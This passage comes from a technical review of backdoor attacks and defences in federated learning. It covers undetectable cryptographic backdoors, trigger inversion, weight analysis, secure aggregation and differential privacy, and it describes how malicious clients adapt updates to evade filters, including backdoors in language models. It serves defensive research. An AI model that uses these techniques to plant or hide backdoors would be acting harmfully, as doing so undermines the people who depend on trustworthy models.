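However, we can conclude little from this result about the models that servers actually handle. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a network built to encode a logic puzzle may be much harder to check than one trained on photographs. The result also concerns detecting any difference from the correct labelling function, which is a stricter test than a server needs. Any real image classifier makes some mistakes even without an attack, so the server already knows that its model differs from that function. It needs to know whether an attacker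 introduced some of the errors.

### Regions too small for gradient search

Many detection methods look for a backdoor by gradient search, which starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in whichever direction most increases a suspicious output. In their third result, Wang and colleagues describe two networks that such a search cannot tell apart.

Both networks take n numbers between 0 and 1. One always outputs zero, while the other outputs zero unless the average of the numbers exceeds a threshold, in which case it outputs the excess. Below the threshold both networks are flat, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. If the region above the threshold is tiny, a search from a random starting point will almost certainly fail.

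The printed proof contains an error. It sets the threshold at one half, so the networks differ where the coordinates sum to more than n/2. The main text and the appendix both call this region exponentially small, and the appendix cites Hoeffding's inequality to bound its share of all inputs by e^(−n/2). The region contains half of all inputs, because replacing every coordinate x with 1 − x swaps the inputs above the threshold with those below it. A random starting point would therefore land inside it half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average exceeds its expected value by a margin t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The expected average here equals the threshold, so t is zero and the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

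Setting the threshold to three quarters fixes the proof. The margin becomes 1/4 and the bound becomes exp(−n/8), which for n = 1,000 is e^(−125), or about 5 × 10^(−55). The rest of the argument still works, although the largest difference between the two networks shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4.

The repaired result rules out only searches that start from random points. A defender who read the weights of this network would see that it responds most strongly when every input is at its maximum. Trained networks are far harder to read, but a defender with real data has better starting points than random ones. Natural photographs are a negligible share of all possible images too, but a defender who already has a few doesn't need to find them by chance.

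### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to get a much stronger kind of result. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The definition has a black-box version and a stronger white-box version, in which the algorithm also gets the weights, as a federated server does.

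Their black-box construction works for any model. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature that only the attacker can produce, and it requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse). Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, but they still could not efficiently find any input on which the model misbehaves.

The white-box constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks like random noise but contains a secret pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. For the other, it would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. The proof holds even when the detector has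 the training data as well as the weights, so access to that data would not let a server detect the backdoor in these models.

The attacker in these proofs is a company that trains the whole model for a customer and controls the random numbers. A malicious client in federated learning has far less control. The server normally chooses the initial weights and averages each client's update with others, and honest clients keep training the result. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition. They also leave open how well the white-box backdoors survive further training.

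*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) brought the theory closer to practical models by extending the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. The attack succeeded on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 trigger images. Three detectors that try to reconstruct triggers had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. The attacker again supplies the entire model. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has the same kind of random noise added. A federated server has the weights from before a client changed them, so it might detect the noise even if it could not tell what the noise was hiding. Honest clients have no reason to add such noise unless the system calls for it to protect privacy.

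In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoored models so statistically close to honest ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector tell them apart. The attacker has to draw a random first layer that stays fixed during training. The backdoor also works differently from the earlier ones, making very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs. They add that one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the secret can produce stronger adversarial examples. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) covers a wider range of modern networks but has no full white-box proof, and calls its claim of undetectability conjectural.

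Kaneko (2026) replied in October with *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training on these examples teaches the model the rule for recognising the trigger, and a defender can learn it the same way. If the attacker needed 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training procedure and recover a rule that works about as well. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot enter the model this way. Tests on four language models were consistent with this argument. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at the level of chance.

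Kaneko's argument rules out a cryptographic guarantee for a large class of ordinary attacks, but a federated server could seldom use it. It requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which the server doesn't have. It also doesn't cover attackers who change weights directly, as malicious clients can, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that a model has one.

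### Triggers that are ordinary features

Even if the server had unlimited computing power and could list every feature that affects the model's answers, it would still have to decide which ones an attacker had planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can do this without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one experiment they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture of something else contained a hat. The training images were plausible and correctly labelled, so even a server that could inspect the data might not have flagged them. They also describe how, without any attacker, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the unmodified dataset answer "tennis ball", just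 as a planted trigger would.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, existing defences all rely on assumptions about the attack. Some assume that the trigger is small. Others assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, or that they make the model worse on clean examples. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it.

They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when one more such example is added to the training set. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor than the one the attacker planted. The assumption is sensible because it is tied to the attack's success, but testing it takes data. To illustrate the idea on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000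 models on random halves of a poisoned training set, which a federated server can't do because it has no training set.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses statistical reasoning to reach a similar conclusion, that under very general conditions no detector can work if it assumes nothing about the attacker. A detector can still work well against attacks that fit its assumptions. But the server has to choose those assumptions before it knows the attack, and an adaptive attacker can choose the attack afterwards.

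### Reconstructing a trigger usually takes data

The usual way to look for a backdoor in a finished model is to work backwards from the model to the trigger, a method called trigger inversion or trigger reconstruction. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known version. It relies on the fact that a small patch makes a backdoored model assign any image to the attacker's class, whereas changing an image's class normally takes much larger alterations.

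For each class t, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image. The altered image is (1 − m) × x + m × p. The search tries to minimise

sum over sample images x of [error in classifying the altered x as t] + λ × (size of m)

The first part rewards patterns that turn every sample into class t, the second rewards small patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. The defender repeats this for every class and compares the sizes of the patterns. If nine classes need patterns of about 150 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

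The method needs data because the sum runs over sample images. A trigger works on many different inputs, so the search has to test candidate patterns on many inputs too. Random noise is a poor substitute for real images because the model never learned to classify it, and a pattern that changes the model's answers on noise may not change them on photographs. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore assume that the defender has a set of correctly labelled samples.

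The set of clean samples can be small. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes trigger inversion as starting from a model and "a few clean images". According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), DeBackdoor needs samples amounting to less than 1% of the training set, which would be fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10. In federated learning, the server may lack even these. *FLIP* (2022) assumes that it has none and leaves trigger inversion to honest clients.

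But *FilterFL* (2023) shows that a server doesn't always need real data. Its server generates candidate images, then keeps those that cause misclassification when laid over other images. The method depends on triggers being easy for a model to learn and strong enough to override the rest of an image. This is a good description of a patch of pixels, but it fits a semantic trigger such as green cars much less well, because the server cannot lay greenness over a photograph of a dog.

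Reconstruction can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a highly effective pattern for any class, including classes with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search had found a natural feature, as Khaddaj and colleagues' argument would predict.

Text generated by a language model is another possible substitute for data, because language models sometimes reproduce their training text. A server could generate text from the model and look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

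Gradient search also does badly on text. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) tested three such methods, and none recovered the planted trigger. They instead found generic strings that break the model's safeguards. Ranking candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. A server could do this if its list of candidates included the trigger and it knew which behaviour to look for.

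### The traces that practical backdoors leave

Most attackers do not use cryptographic constructions, and ordinary backdoors often leave traces in the weights. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights and needs no inputs. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set to compare with, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

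This is evidence that a server without data can learn something from a model. Some defences for federated learning, such as MARS, already inspect weights without using data. But building a reference set means obtaining or training comparable models, and training them takes suitable data. TrojAI also found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues say that these make the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. Finding such a shortcut would be a good reason to repair the model, but it would not confirm an attack.

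The server also cannot count on these traces remaining detectable. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that every backdoor changes the weights, however the attacker plants it, and that attack designers have paid too little attention to defences that examine the weights. Detectors may therefore have succeeded partly because attackers were not trying to evade them. The paper also aims to design backdoored models whose weights are hard to distinguish from those of clean ones.

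A server might instead weaken backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one method, which averages the model's answers over many slightly randomised copies of each input. This cancels triggers that depend on a small change to the input, if the defender knows roughly how large the change can be. However, an attacker who knows the amount of randomness can use a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor without access to the weights. The guarantees require the true labels to follow suitable mathematical patterns. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing backdoors from ordinary trained models without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

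## What if privacy protection hides individual updates as well?

Krum, FLAME and FedSurrogate all compare clients' updates with one another, so the server needs access to each one. But an update can reveal the private data used to compute it, so some federated systems hide individual updates from the server. The server then gets only their sum, and it can't use this kind of filter unless it can run the filter without access to each update.

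### What an update reveals

In the simplest case, a server can recover a client's data by division. Suppose a unit in a model's first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a constant called the bias. If a client trains on a single example, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias times the matching input. With inputs of (3, 5) and a bias gradient of 0.2, the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.0), and dividing them by 0.2 recovers (3, 5).

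Recovering the inputs is harder when an update combines several examples. If the client also trains on an example with inputs (1, 1) and a bias gradient of 0.3, the gradients total (0.9, 1.3) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (1.8, 2.6), which matches neither example's inputs.

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews this method and a slower one, where the server adjusts dummy data until they produce the gradient it received. Both work best when clients take one training step on a few examples. In later attacks, a dishonest server alters the model it sends out so that the clients' gradients reveal more. One such attack, SEER, can recover an image from a batch of 512.

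Wang and Li think the practical danger is limited. Clients can detect most of these alterations by examining the model before they train it. SEER is harder to spot, but it depends on a kind of network layer that federated systems commonly avoid, and it is much less effective when clients take several training steps.

However, a server can learn private facts without reconstructing anything. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular image was in the training data. With four clients, a server that only observed was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An observing client, which sees the global model but not other clients' updates, was right 73% of the time. Four clients is a very small federation, but the gap suggests that individual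 updates reveal more than the global model does.

### How secure aggregation hides updates

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the updates without seeing any of them. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

The three honest clients' updates to the first weight were +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, or 3, 1 and −1 in tenths. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 47, clients 1 and 3 share 82, and clients 2 and 3 share 15. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 132 becomes 32 and −31 becomes 69.

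| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +47 +82 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | −47 +15 | 69 |
| 3 | −1 | −82 −15 | 2 |

The messages add up to 103, which wraps round to 3, the true sum. Dividing by three gives an average of +0.1, as it did without masks. Each message on its own looks to the server like a random number between 0 and 99, and a 32 is as likely to come from one update as from any other.

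If client 3 lost its connection, the server would have 32 and 69, which give 1 instead of the correct 4. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the missing masks.

The masks do not limit what a client sends. If client 3 were malicious and replaced its −1 with 29, its message would be 32, and the sum would be 33. That sum might look suspicious, but the server could not identify the client responsible. A more careful attacker would choose a number that left the sum looking ordinary.

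If the server cannot see individual updates, it cannot run most tests on them. Krum needs the distances between updates, FLAME needs their directions, the trimmed mean has to sort them, and FoolsGold needs each client's history. The server also cannot add a single client's update to the global model and examine the result.

Some defences can still be used because they need only the sum of the updates. The server can still inspect the new global model, clip the sum or add noise to it. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists others, such as applying only the largest entries of the sum, or training several global models on random subsets of clients and choosing each answer by a vote across the models. Clients can also clip their own updates before masking them, though a malicious client can skip this step.

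Bagdasaryan and colleagues described this conflict between anomaly detection and secure aggregation in 2018. They concluded that secure aggregation makes backdoor attacks easier, because the server can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to a client.

Secure aggregation does not fully protect privacy. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dishonest operator could simulate every client except one and have the simulated clients send zeros. The sum would then be the remaining client's update.

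### Proving that a hidden update follows a rule

Cryptography lets a client prove one fact about its update without revealing anything else, so the server does not have to choose between seeing the whole update and seeing nothing.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) applies this to norm clipping. Each client sends its update in a sealed form that it cannot change later, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is within the server's limit. The server can set this limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. A small minority of clients cannot move the median far by lying about the lengths of their updates.

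Researchers tested how much a limit on update size helps, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and attackers who knew the limit and adapted to it. Without a limit, a single client chosen for a single round could plant a backdoor by greatly enlarging its update, but the limit stopped this.

It was much less effective against a client that took part in every round and targeted rare inputs, such as Southwest Airlines planes or sevens written in the European style. Attack success reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. When the attacker targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, success stayed below 10% because honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled examples to counteract the attack. Adding an artificial trigger to common images removed that protection, since no honest client had images with the trigger.

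In these attacks on rare inputs, the client could follow the protocol exactly but train on mislabelled data. Its proof would still be valid, because the proof shows only that the length of the update is within the limit. It does not show whether the data were correctly labelled.

Lycklama and colleagues consider the remaining risk small in large deployments, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to be present round after round. That argument is reasonable for phones, but in a federation of a dozen hospitals, one malicious hospital could take part in every round.

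Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system, EIFFeL, handles a much wider range of rules. A client can prove that its update passes any public test built from additions and multiplications, as long as the test judges one update at a time. The other clients check the proof under the server's supervision, and fewer than a third of them may be malicious. The server then receives

sum = (updates of all honest clients) + (updates of some malicious clients that passed the test)

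A backdoor can enter through the second part. The first part assumes that every honest client's update passes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by saying that a client whose update would fail has no incentive to take part. The assumption rules out false positives by definition. An honest client with rare data could run the public test on its own update, see that it fails and stay out, so the model would never learn from its data. A malicious client could run the same test and adjust its update until it passed.

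The four tests also needed data, because the server set their thresholds using 10,000 images of its own. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, each round took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB of data per client. Keeping time and data use that low required compressing updates from 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which reduced accuracy by about 7%.

Later systems have mostly improved on speed and reliability. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL can detect an invalid update but cannot remove it from the sum, so one attacker could repeatedly halt training. EIFFeL removes invalid updates, but its overhead grows with the square of the number of clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes them in three rounds of messages, regardless of how many clients take part. According to the paper, malicious clients can then affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted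 range. A patient attacker could still plant a backdoor on rare inputs this way.

Tests that better distinguish malicious updates from honest ones are harder to verify with zero-knowledge proofs. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) restricts its aggregation rule to operations that suit these proofs. It reports that clustering, which FLAME depends on, and sorting, which the trimmed mean depends on, are considerably harder to verify.

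### Running a filter on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs rules such as Krum on encrypted updates. The clients encrypt their updates and multiply them all by the same secret number. Two or more servers then calculate the differences between the encrypted updates and jointly decrypt the results.

For Krum, every squared distance is multiplied by r², which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example with seven clients, Krum's best score was 0.0225, and the honest client with rare data scored 14.65. If r is 10, the servers get scores of 2.25 and 1,465 and select the same update as before.

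The servers check one another's calculations, and at least one of them must be honest. These checks ensure that the servers apply the chosen rule correctly, but the result still has all the rule's faults, including Krum's tendency to reject honest clients with rare data.

The updates also stay hidden only as long as r stays secret. For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt r times the difference between two clients' updates for each weight. If two clients gave their own updates to a server, it could divide the decrypted value by the difference between those updates to find r, and then work out every other client's update.

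The method is expensive for rules that compare every pair of clients. With 200 clients and a small model of 100,000 weights, Krum required 26 GB of communication, while a simple length check required 0.005 GB. (The number of pairs roughly quadruples when the number of clients doubles, but the reported cost only doubled between 100 and 200 clients, so the 26 GB may be too low.)

Kasyap and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to 90% on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% malicious clients, for both a backdoor attack and an attack on overall performance. This shows that encryption did not stop the rules from working. High accuracy is weak evidence about backdoors, though, because a successful backdoor would leave accuracy almost unchanged.

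The need for independent servers may be a greater obstacle than cost. Ma and colleagues note that industry has consistently used a single server. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of Meta, which would have to find an independent company willing to do an equal share of the computing for a model that only Meta wanted.

### Limiting every client's influence

Differential privacy avoids the problem of identifying attackers by limiting how much any one client can change the result. For any outcome of training, it requires that

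P(outcome with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the client) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. In central differential privacy, the server clips each update and adds random noise to the total. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training.

Although it was designed for privacy, differential privacy also limits how much an attacker can change the probability that the final model has the backdoor. Suppose that probability is 0.1% without an attacker. With ε = 3, and ignoring δ, one attacker can raise it by a factor of at most e³, or about 20, to 2%. Two attackers can raise it by a factor of at most e⁶, or about 400, to 40%. With three attackers, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

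Noise often works better in practice than this guarantee suggests. Naseri and colleagues tested it over 300 rounds with one attacker in every round. The digit task had 2,400 clients, with 24 selected per round, and the trigger was a single altered pixel. The CIFAR-10 task had 100 clients, with 10 selected per round, and the attacker labelled red cars as cats. The table gives attack success first, then main-task accuracy.

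| Defence | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 92% | 90% / 84% |
| Clipping only | 7% / about 90% | 26% / about 84% |
| Local, ε = 3 (digits) or 2.5 | 10% / 62% | 10% / 67% |
| Central, ε = 3 (digits) or 2.8 | 6% / 78% | 8% / 78% |
| Central, ε = 8 (digits) or 6 | 38% / 83% | 48% / 82% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy stops backdoors more effectively than clipping alone. In summarising the digit results, they compare it with a looser clipping limit, which left attack success at 37%. The tighter limit in the table stopped backdoors almost as well as central differential privacy and reduced accuracy far less. On CIFAR-10, differential privacy has a clearer advantage but lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

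Central differential privacy was less useful on text. In tweet sentiment classification, it cut attack success from 95% to 15%, but main-task accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, which is little better than guessing between positive and negative. In word prediction, attack success with it was still between 39% and 50% for three trigger sentences.

Another weakness of local differential privacy is that the server relies on clients to add the noise. When attackers skipped the noise and honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than it had with no defence.

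These experiments do not directly test the formal guarantee, because the ε in central differential privacy is calculated on the assumption that the server picks clients at random, whereas the experiments put an attacker in every round. Taking part in every round also helps the attacker if the noise is independent from round to round, because much of it then cancels out. After 100 rounds, a steady push in one direction is 100 times as large as in one round, while the accumulated noise is typically only ten times as large. Honest clients' updates can still counteract the attack, but Lycklama and colleagues' results suggest that they seldom do so on rare inputs.

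Since then, the accuracy cost of differential privacy has fallen, at least at Google. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that models for Gboard, the company's Android keyboard, now train faster and reach better accuracy with a smaller ε, which means stronger privacy. The new system collects all the data before training starts, so it can space out each device's contributions to best suit the noise. These results do not measure resistance to backdoors.

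### Trusted hardware and current practice

The new Gboard system depends on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor where a program can run without the machine's operator being able to read its memory. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a phone uses this proof to check, before sending any data, that the program's digital fingerprint matches the one published with the source code.

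Google's older system followed the usual pattern of federated learning. Phones calculated updates, and secure aggregation with differential privacy limited what the server could learn from them. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, now in production, phones upload encrypted training data instead. Each upload comes with a fixed list of the programs allowed to process it, and only protected hardware running one of those programs can get the key. Google publishes the programs in a log, and its staff see only the results a program releases. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a production system of this kind for collecting usage statistics.

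Because training now happens on Google's servers, a malicious phone can no longer send a specially constructed update. It can only supply bad data, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues found to be a much weaker attack. Phones also no longer need a copy of the model each round to train it.

The program inside the hardware can read the training data, so it could in principle inspect the data for signs of an attack, or calculate each client's update and run any filter on it. If the program is public, attackers can see what the filter looks for. But the design by Daly and colleagues lets the operator load private code that processes each user's data separately, and that code could include a secret test. A filter that compared users with one another would have to be in the public program.

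The hardware certifies that an approved program processed the data out of the operator's sight, but not that the data are genuine. Daly and colleagues describe Intel's OpenFL as putting protected hardware on the clients too, so that the server can confirm which training code they ran. That would rule out altered updates, but the approved code would still train on mislabelled photographs.

The hardware is not perfectly secure either. Eichner and colleagues say their design does not cover physical tampering, processor flaws, or attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use. A breach would also expose more than in the older system, because phones now upload their training data.

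Other companies have made different choices. Daly and colleagues describe a system at Meta in which phones still calculate the updates and protected hardware on the server combines them. Eichner and colleagues say that Apple encrypts updates with new keys each round and combines them in memory with differential privacy, but has not published its phone or server code.

Even a program that can read every training example may be unable to confirm an attack on a keyboard model. Naseri and colleagues used "living in London is cheap" as one of their backdoor sentences, with "cheap" as the attacker's chosen output. An honest user could have typed that sentence, and text typed on a phone has no separate label that could be plainly wrong, as "bird" would be on a photograph of a car.

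## What does the shared global model tell an attacker?

Ordinary federated learning gives clients the global model's weights because they need them to train, even when secure aggregation hides the clients' updates from the server. A malicious client can save each copy it receives and compare it with the next. From the differences, it can estimate what the average honest client sent, check whether the server accepted its own last update, and infer something about other clients' private data.

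Molina-Coronado's second objection to server-side defences is that attackers can study the aggregated model to evade them. How serious the objection is depends on how much a client can learn from the model and whether a defence placed elsewhere would reveal less.

### The average honest update

The server makes the new global model by adding the average update to the old one, so anyone with both models can recover the average by subtraction. In the example with three clients, the model moved from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.1, 1.1), so the average update was (+0.1, +0.1). The first client sent (+0.3, −0.1). It can subtract this from three times the average to get the sum of the other two updates, (0, +0.4), which means they averaged (0, +0.2). Molina-Coronado notes that an attacker who cannot see honest updates can use the change in the global model as a stand-in for them.

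This gives a good estimate of the centre of the honest updates. Suppose that honest updates to one weight average 1.0 and have a standard deviation s of 0.5, so that about 95% of them lie between 0 and 2. The average of n independent updates has a standard deviation of

s / √n

With 100 clients, the standard deviation of the average is s/10, or 0.05, so the average falls between 0.9 and 1.1 in about 95% of rounds. With 10,000 clients, it is s/100. An attacker therefore learns less about any individual client from a larger round, but can estimate the typical client more precisely.

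The average does not show how widely the updates are spread. Updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 average 1.0, and so do updates of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. An update of 1.6 would stand out in the first group but not in the second. Attackers who control several phones can get a rough idea of the spread without comparing models. Each compromised phone still holds its owner's data, and training on those data in the normal way produces an honest update.

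The estimate is also one round old, because the attacker can calculate it only when the next model arrives. This matters little to a hospital that takes part in every round, since the model usually changes slowly. A phone that takes part in round 10 and again in round 510 can only calculate the sum of 500 average updates. That sum shows how the model has changed overall, but it is a poor guide to what an honest client would send in round 510.

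An attacker who knows the average update also doesn't necessarily know what an individual honest update looks like. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured updates from clients training on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In rounds of 50 clients, the updates were on average almost at right angles to each other. The length of the average update shrank roughly with the square root of the number of clients, so quadrupling the clients roughly halved it. The average would have kept most of its length if the updates had mostly pointed in the same direction.

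If 100 honest clients send updates of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the average has a length of 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each update, which is an angle of 84 degrees. The average is therefore unlike any honest update, and how much it helps an attacker depends on the filter. Krum favours updates that are close to the others, so an attacker would mostly need to know the average. To pass tests of length and direction, an attacker would also need to know how spread out the honest updates are.

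Honest updates can differ so much that a malicious one fits in even if the attacker has no precise estimate of them. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined a round with 16 honest clients and 4 malicious ones whose attack was designed to avoid detection. The cosine similarity between pairs of honest updates ranged from −0.54 to 0.77. The similarity between malicious and honest updates was about −0.08, well inside that range.

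### The filter's decision

The global model differs depending on whether the server accepts or rejects a client's update. The client receives this model, so it may be able to work out what the server decided. Wan and colleagues describe a published attack that used such feedback to adapt its later updates and evade existing defences.

If an attacker can tell which of its updates a filter rejects, the filter may catch a much smaller share of them than it did in testing. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious updates. An attacker who tries a different kind of update each time, without learning the results, gets about one in twenty through. An attacker who sees the results also needs about twenty attempts on average to find a kind that passes. But if the filter treats the same kind of update alike in every round, the attacker can then keep sending that kind, and the filter will keep accepting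 it.

A hospital that takes part in every round could make those twenty attempts in twenty rounds. In the word-prediction task by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server picked 100 of 80,000 participants per round, so one phone would take part about once in 800 rounds and need about 16,000 rounds to make twenty attempts. The eight phones in their attack would together need about 2,000. An attacker would also find it harder to tell whether the server accepted an update in a large round, because one accepted update among 100 supplies only a hundredth of the average.

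Because attackers know the trigger, they can also get cruder feedback by measuring the attack success rate on every global model they receive, which the server cannot do. If the rate falls, they can infer that something is weakening the backdoor, but not whether the cause is a filter or other clients' honest training.

### Other clients' data

Researchers showed early on that participants could learn about one another's data from a shared model. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 2 to 30 participants. In one, the participants trained a model to recognise smiles, and the attacker tried to tell from the combined updates whether the photographs showed people in sunglasses. The attacker scored about 0.8 with 12 participants, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and did worse as the number of participants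 grew.

Even with 30 participants training on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the attacker could still recognise many of the authors, probably because those authors used distinctive combinations of words. In tests with standard federated averaging and three or five participants, the attacker detected the presence of two people's faces but failed with two others. The attacker also needed its own labelled examples of what it was looking for, and could not always tell which participant the information came from.

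A client can now recover whole sentences of other clients' training data from the global model. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, using a client that followed the protocol and only studied the global models before and after a round. Four other clients had each trained a small language model on 32 short passages from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 passages word for word and produced no false ones.

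The total amount of text mattered more than the number of clients it came from. With 512 passages of up to eight tokens (words or parts of words), the attacker recovered 43% when they came from 64 clients and 41% when they came from 4. Recovery fell towards zero once a round contained far more tokens than the model's internal width (768 numbers for the smallest model). A round with 100 phones, each training on 100 passages of 16 tokens, would contain 160,000 tokens, about 200 times that width. Large phone deployments are therefore much safer from this attack than small groups of companies or hospitals, although wider models need more text for the same protection. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100% precision, meaning no false sentences, but in one test with longer texts a third of the sentences were false.

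Both attacks compare models from before and after a round. Someone with only the finished model seems to learn less. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) prompted models trained by three clients with the openings of one client's texts and checked whether the continuations resembled another client's texts. They found matches for 1.4% of openings from dialogues, 0.8% from question answering, 0.05% from summarisation and none from classification. For dialogues, the continuations resembled the same client's texts only slightly more often, at 1.5%. Some of the matches may therefore have been stock phrases, especially as the test also counted paraphrases and similar ideas.

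An attacker can also change its updates to make other clients' data easier to extract. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) calls such an attacker a "maliciously curious client". This client sends manipulated updates, as a backdoor attacker does, but aims to reconstruct other clients' training examples. Melis and colleagues had already tested a milder version, in which a participant trained the shared model to separate examples with and without the feature it was looking for.

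The attack in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* combines manipulated updates with a method for reconstructing data from gradients. The paper reports that the attack can succeed despite robust aggregation on the server and privacy measures on the clients, and that standard defences of both kinds can make data leakage worse.

Defences against malicious updates can harm privacy. Krum, for example, replaces the average with one client's update, so every client that receives the next model can recover that update exactly by subtracting the previous model. A filter that keeps 11 of 20 clients has a weaker form of the same problem, because it leaves fewer updates to obscure each client's own.

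### Would moving the defence stop the leaks?

Clients can calculate the average update and look for traces of one another's data whether or not anyone runs a defence. Moving every check from the server to the clients would not prevent this, because the server would still have to send them the model to train.

Molina-Coronado illustrates the problem with an attacker who makes malicious updates resemble honest ones. The attack relies mostly on the average update, so server-side defences may leak no more than others, but the leak hurts them more. A filter that has access only to updates must judge them by how closely they resemble one another, and the global model helps attackers create that resemblance. A defence that tested the model's behaviour on real data would be less affected by how ordinary the updates looked.

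A client-side defence that never accepts or rejects updates has no filtering decision to reveal. But attackers could still measure how well their trigger worked after each round, and would notice if honest clients were repairing the model during training.

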